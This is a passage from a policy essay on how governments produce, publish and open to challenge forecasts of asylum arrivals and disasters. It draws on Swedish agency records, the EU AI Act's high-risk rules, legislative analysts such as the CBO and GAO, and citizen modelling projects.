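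Publishing a forecast can also put pressure on the government to act. Voters who hear that many refugees are likely to come may expect the government to prepare, even if it has other priorities. This gives ministers a reason to withhold unwelcome forecasts.

Data can serve the same purpose in a disaster. On the day of the Valencia floods, Mazón messaged his ministers proposing to "flood the media with data" to make the government look alert. One of them gave the messages to the judge, according to RTVE's *Mazón, el día de la dana* (2026). Even if the figures were all correct, publishing them did not warn people along the ravine.

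Some of the conditions that Angenendt and colleagues described have changed since 2023. A yearly projection now has a set role in the decision on the solidarity pool, and experts from member states discuss the asylum agency's forecasts. It is harder to rule out that politicians use forecasts to legitimise their decisions. The Council's decision on the 2026 pool cites the projection in support of a figure reached by bargaining, but the Council may have cited it only because it had a duty to consider it. The citation therefore does not prove that ministers were trying to disguise a compromise.

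Interviews can reveal motives that public documents rarely mention, but 26 interviews cannot show how common each motive is. Officials may also notice politics more readily in others than in themselves, as the ministry representatives may have done when they complained of competitive behaviour by other ministries. Interviews also cannot establish whether a minister would have made the same decision without the forecast. A better test is whether decisions change when forecasts do. The solidarity pool offers weak evidence that they do not, since ministers settled on the same yearly rate in both rounds.

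### From single cases to ministers and parliaments

The experiments on algorithmic advice mostly concern decisions about one teacher, defendant or borrower. Legislators instead see one forecast figure for a whole country, argue about it in public, and may wait a year to learn whether it was right. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for more research on organisational and institutional problems as well as individual bias.

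The closest evidence comes from a study of politicians reading ordinary statistics. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 Danish politicians figures comparing providers of public services. The politicians often misread figures that conflicted with their views on public and private provision. Giving them more evidence made this worse, because they relied even more on their existing views.

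The figures in that study described past performance and did not come from AI, so the result may not apply to AI forecasts. If it does, a legislator who wants stricter border controls will readily believe a forecast of high arrivals and look for faults in a low one. A more detailed forecast might then give both sides more material for their arguments without bringing them closer to agreement. A parliament could test this by giving randomly chosen members either a high or a low forecast for an invented country, with the same description of the method, and asking how much they trust it.

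## How a forecast can be kept open to challenge

If an agency publishes only a single figure, such as 50,000, a critic can call it too high or too low but can't point to a mistake. To find one, a critic needs to know exactly what the agency predicted, which data and assumptions it used, how wide the likely range is, and how accurate its earlier forecasts were. A rival estimate also helps. Members of parliament need all this before they vote. A judge reviewing an evacuation order needs to know what information the mayor had when giving it, and residents need an explanation they can follow without training in statistics.

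The table applies this list to the US National Hurricane Center's Atlantic forecasts and to the July 2026 asylum forecast by Sweden's migration agency, Migrationsverket.

| What a critic needs | Hurricane forecast | Swedish asylum forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Position of the storm's centre and top wind speed, up to five days ahead | Asylum applications per calendar year, as defined until 11 June 2026 |
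| Data | Mostly public measurements | The agency's own records, some of which it stopped publishing for a time on 12 June |
| Assumptions | A written discussion of the models and the weather | A list of the laws, bills and decisions taken into account |
| Range | A cone on the map, based on errors in recent years | None for the headline figures |
| Past record | A yearly report on errors | A comparison with the previous forecast and the budget |
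| Rival estimate | Several public and private models | No second official forecast of the same figure |

Sweden does best at making its assumptions open to challenge. Its migration agency, Migrationsverket, bases its main forecast on existing law and on reforms that are far advanced. In April 2025 this rule required it to assume that temporary protection for Ukrainians would end in March 2026, regardless of how the war went. Its *Verksamhets- och utgiftsprognos* (2025) therefore included an alternative scenario with a one-year extension, which let readers see how much of the forecast depended on that one decision. The protection was later extended by a year.

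The Swedish agency's instructions allow alternative scenarios only when needed and after discussion with the Justice Ministry. A minister could use that discussion to discourage an unwelcome scenario. Parliament would be better protected if its committees could request alternative scenarios themselves. Even so, Sweden's forecast is far easier to challenge than the European Commission's yearly projection, whose figures are classified.

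### Sweden's record

On 20 October 2025, Migrationsverket, the Swedish migration agency, forecast 6,500 asylum seekers for the year in *Verksamhets- och utgiftsprognos, oktober 2025*. Länsstyrelserna, the county administrations, later reported 6,734 first-time applicants, so the forecast was less than 4% too low. But if people applied at an even rate through the year, only about 1,300 of the applications were still to come when the forecast was published, and the shortfall of 234 was about 18% of those.

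Earlier forecasts can be much further off. In July 2015 the agency expected about 74,000 asylum seekers that year, and about 163,000 came.

Sweden's courts publish a more useful record, which shows past outcomes, new forecasts and the size of each revision in one table. The figures below, from Sveriges Domstolar (2025, 2026), are for new asylum cases in the courts.

| Forecast round | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
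|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third round of 2025 | 3,500 | 2,700 | 3,900 | 6,200 |
| Fourth round of 2025 | 3,800 | 3,500 | 3,550 | 5,500 |
| First round of 2026 | 3,985 (actual) | 3,200 | 4,200 | 5,700 |
| Second round of 2026 | | 3,200 | 2,800 | 1,900 |

The two forecasts for 2025 were too low by 485 and 185 cases. Both were closer than repeating the 2024 total of 5,555, which would have been wrong by 1,570, but the forecasters already had data for much of the year. The courts cut their forecast for 2028 by two-thirds between two rounds, probably because the migration agency made a new assumption about the return programme for Ukrainians. A member of parliament who sees these figures together can tell that the 2028 forecast is too unstable to justify building a new courthouse.

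The agency also admits some mistakes. In October 2024 it wrote that it had "probably underestimated" how much a higher salary threshold and the weak economy would affect work permit applications, as The Local (2024) reported.

Regular forecasts let parliament see when a budget no longer matches expected spending. *Utgiftsområde 08 Migration*, part of the Swedish government's budget bill, proposed 13.5 billion kronor for migration in 2026. By July the agency expected to spend 10.9 billion. More than half of the gap is in a budget line that includes grants for immigrants who move back to their countries of origin. The government had set aside 1.6 billion kronor for that line, but the agency now expected to use 179 million, with about 500 people a year receiving a grant. The gap therefore came more from overestimating how many people would take the grants than from misjudging how many would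 arrive.

Migrationsverket has a stake in its own figures. In its budget request for 2027–2029, it asked for 533 million kronor more for its own administration in 2027, while expecting lower costs elsewhere. The new laws it has to apply may well justify the increase, but parliament should not have to rely on the agency alone to judge that. The Finnish Immigration Service shares the work more widely, making its forecasts three times a year with a network of public authorities and other stakeholders.

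### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main duties in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to AI systems classified as high-risk. Developers must document these systems, check the training data and make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists four high-risk uses in this field: lie detection, assessing the risk a person poses, helping to examine applications, and detecting or identifying people.

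A forecast of arrivals might seem to belong under risk assessment, since the Act mentions "a risk of irregular migration". But the risk must be one "posed by a natural person". In *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission concludes that systems that only forecast total flows are not high-risk, as long as nobody can identify individuals from the results. The draft treats disaster forecasts similarly. What matters is how closely a system is linked to a decision about a person or an emergency crew:

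| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Forecasts migration flows from combined data | No |
| Calculates overstay rates by route, which another program uses to flag named travellers | Yes |
| Flags a group as a health risk, so that officials test everyone on a flight | No |
| Models how a wildfire could spread | No |
| Interprets flood or fire risk to help commanders place crews in advance | Exempt, because it only prepares a human decision |
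| Predicts a wildfire and clearly recommends where to send crews | Yes |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart because people make the final decision in both. A developer could perhaps avoid the high-risk category by presenting a recommendation as background information. The Commission tries to prevent this by stating that adding a human reviewer does not by itself make a system low-risk. That is sensible, given the mixed results of experiments on human oversight.

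As the flight example shows, the Act's high-risk category covers individual risk scores but can leave out measures that treat a whole group alike. By the same reasoning, a forecast that leads a government to close a border to everyone would not be high-risk, even though it could harm more people than an individual risk score at passport control.

In a joint statement published by Statewatch, campaigners asked legislators to ban predictive systems used to "interdict, curtail and prevent migration". Four groups led the campaign, and another 163 organisations and 29 individuals supported it, according to Access Now. The European Parliament proposed a milder rule, which would have classed forecasts of migration trends and border crossings as high-risk but kept them legal. The final law left this rule out, according to Niovi Vavoula's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (Verfassungsblog, 2024).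 EDRi, a digital rights network, criticised legislators for leaving forecasting tools off the high-risk list.

The Parliament's proposal would have required developers to document and test their models, but not to open those models to the public. Vavoula points out that high-risk migration systems are registered in a section of the EU's database that only the Commission and national authorities can see. Even there, developers don't have to enter their training data or a summary of the effects on fundamental rights. Citizens would therefore have had little more information with which to challenge a forecast than they have now.

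The high-risk category also fits this problem poorly. A charity that forecasts how many blankets it needs should not face the same duties as a ministry that cites a forecast to suspend asylum. A better law would require any public authority that relies on a forecast for a binding decision to publish the information in the first table, whether or not the forecast came from AI.

The existing duties will also arrive late. The high-risk rules for migration and emergency systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which legislators adopted in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The dates are now:

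- 2 December 2027 for new high-risk systems in these fields, and for older ones whose design changes significantly after that date
- 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities
- 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's large border and visa databases that were in use before August 2027

The guidelines are still a draft, so the Commission could change how they distinguish forecasts from risk assessments. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

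### Analysts who work for the legislature

Legislators can question a ministry's forecast more effectively if they have their own analysts. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so that it would not depend on the president's figures. The office estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and it makes its own migration forecasts. In January 2025 it expected net immigration of about 2 million that year, and in September it cut the figure to about 400,000. The first forecast was badly wrong, but Congress could see the revision and the reasons for it without waiting for the administration.

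The best evidence that governments bias their forecasts comes from public finance. Jeffrey Frankel (2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average, especially at longer lead times:

| Lead time | Budget balance too high by | Economic growth too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| 2 years | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
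| 3 years | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

Frankel found an exception in Chile, where official forecasts were not too optimistic on average. Independent panels there estimate the economy's long-run growth and the long-run price of copper, a major source of revenue, and the finance ministry has to use their estimates in its budget.

Formal independence does not always keep a forecast free of political bias. Rossana Merola and Javier Pérez (2013) studied budget forecasts for 15 European countries and found that those by the European Commission and the OECD shared some of the political bias in the governments' own forecasts. A likely reason is that their staff relied on information from the governments. An independent migration forecaster who got all its data from the interior ministry would have the same problem.

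It is also harder to guess which way a migration forecast will be biased. Finance ministers usually gain from optimistic forecasts, but an interior minister might want a high migration forecast to justify border controls or a low one to show that they work. Averaging the errors of several governments could hide both biases, so researchers should compare each forecast with what the government wanted at the time.

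The EU could copy Chile's arrangement. An independent panel could choose the "class" entered into the Joint Research Centre's model to indicate how busy each route is likely to be, and publish its choices after the year ends. Its members would need to understand conflicts, smuggling and border policy, but not neural networks.

Technology assessment offices help legislators judge whether a type of model is reliable at all. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it withdrew the funding in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, now does some of that work. Britain and Germany still have parliamentary technology assessment offices.

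GAO's *Artificial Intelligence in Natural Hazard Modeling* (2023) covers storms, hurricanes, floods and wildfires. Its analysts interviewed officials, companies and researchers and held a meeting of experts. They found that forecasters were using only a few machine-learning models routinely. Among the obstacles were sparse measurements in rural areas and forecasters' distrust of models they could not understand. The report offers policymakers five options, each with drawbacks:

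| Option | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Improve the collection and sharing of data | New instruments are expensive, and sharing can create security and privacy risks |
| Teach more people about machine learning | Courses may need constant revision |
| Raise pay limits and work more with companies | Partnerships could widen the gap in resources between government and industry |
| Reduce bias and publish the choices behind each model | Models may cost more and take longer to develop |
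| Continue with existing plans | The problems may remain |

The fourth option would most help people who want to challenge a forecast. The third has become more urgent since 2023 because weather services now depend partly on companies' models. But the report contains little guidance on what officials should do with a forecast, and GAO did not examine efforts to reduce the damage from disasters.

The work ran from August 2022 to December 2023. Eighteen months after publication, the National Hurricane Center was already using AI models. A legislature that wants timely advice on AI needs short updates between its long reports.

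Parliaments also use AI themselves. In December 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, published *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*. The guidelines mostly cover internal tools, such as those that transcribe debates or summarise documents, and recommend human oversight, risk assessment and training. These safeguards matter for forecasts too, because if a chatbot shortens a ministry's 50-page forecast to one number, members lose the range and the assumptions they need to question it.

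### Citizens who work with models

*Doing Flood Risk Science Differently* (Stuart Lane and colleagues, 2011) describes how a group of British academics and residents of Pickering, a flood-prone town in Yorkshire, built a flood model together from 2007. Earlier plans had concentrated on flood walls in the town. The group used its model to test whether small dams upstream could hold back enough water to help. A public project later built storage upstream, and officials estimated that it and related measures cut the peak of a flood in December 2015 by 15–20%.

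The residents contributed mainly by asking a different question. An expert could have checked the calculations for the walls and found no errors without ever asking about the valley above the town. Challenging a forecast this way takes many meetings, so it suits a decision about flood defences better than a next-day warning.

Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot to represent the population. In 2020, Climate Assembly UK asked 108 people how the country should reach net-zero emissions. Air passenger numbers were projected to grow by 65% by 2050. Most members supported growth of 25–50%, depending on how fast cleaner technology develops, rather than accepting the projection as something the country had to plan for. An assembly on asylum could similarly start from a range of forecasts and discuss how many places to keep ready and who should pay for them. It too could only advise,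 because voters can't remove its members.

### The costs of openness

People could die while officials debate a forecast in an emergency. A council should therefore examine the model and the threshold for acting on its forecasts before the flood season, and review the results afterwards. For that review, the emergency centre should automatically save every forecast and message with the time it arrived. The judge investigating the Valencia floods has had to reconstruct much of the day from testimony and phone messages.

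Some data must stay private. If a table shows three asylum seekers of one nationality in a small town, neighbours may be able to work out who they are. The Commission's draft guidelines recognise that such detailed totals can count as personal data. Agencies can publish totals for larger groups and let a court, an auditor or a parliamentary committee examine the rest in private. This protects individuals, but the public has to trust the people who saw the full data.

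Politicians can misuse a published forecast, for example by quoting only the top of its range. Angenendt and colleagues warn that migration predictions can be used to stoke fears, but recommend publishing the premises and methods behind them. They are right, because ministers can still leak the number that suits them best from a secret forecast. Putting the range and assumptions next to the headline figure makes a misleading quotation easier to correct. Fixed publication dates, like those in the Swedish government's instructions to its migration agency, also stop ministers from timing a release to suit a debate.

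Experts' time is the hardest requirement to avoid. Few parliaments could spend 16 months on every model, so they should reserve full reviews for forecasts that affect rights or large sums of money. For other forecasts, a standard table like the Swedish courts' takes little work once it is set up, and a computer can update the error figures. General-purpose AI models can now also provide a second estimate with little effort. However, if they draw on the same news and statistics as the ministry, they may make the same mistakes, so agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.
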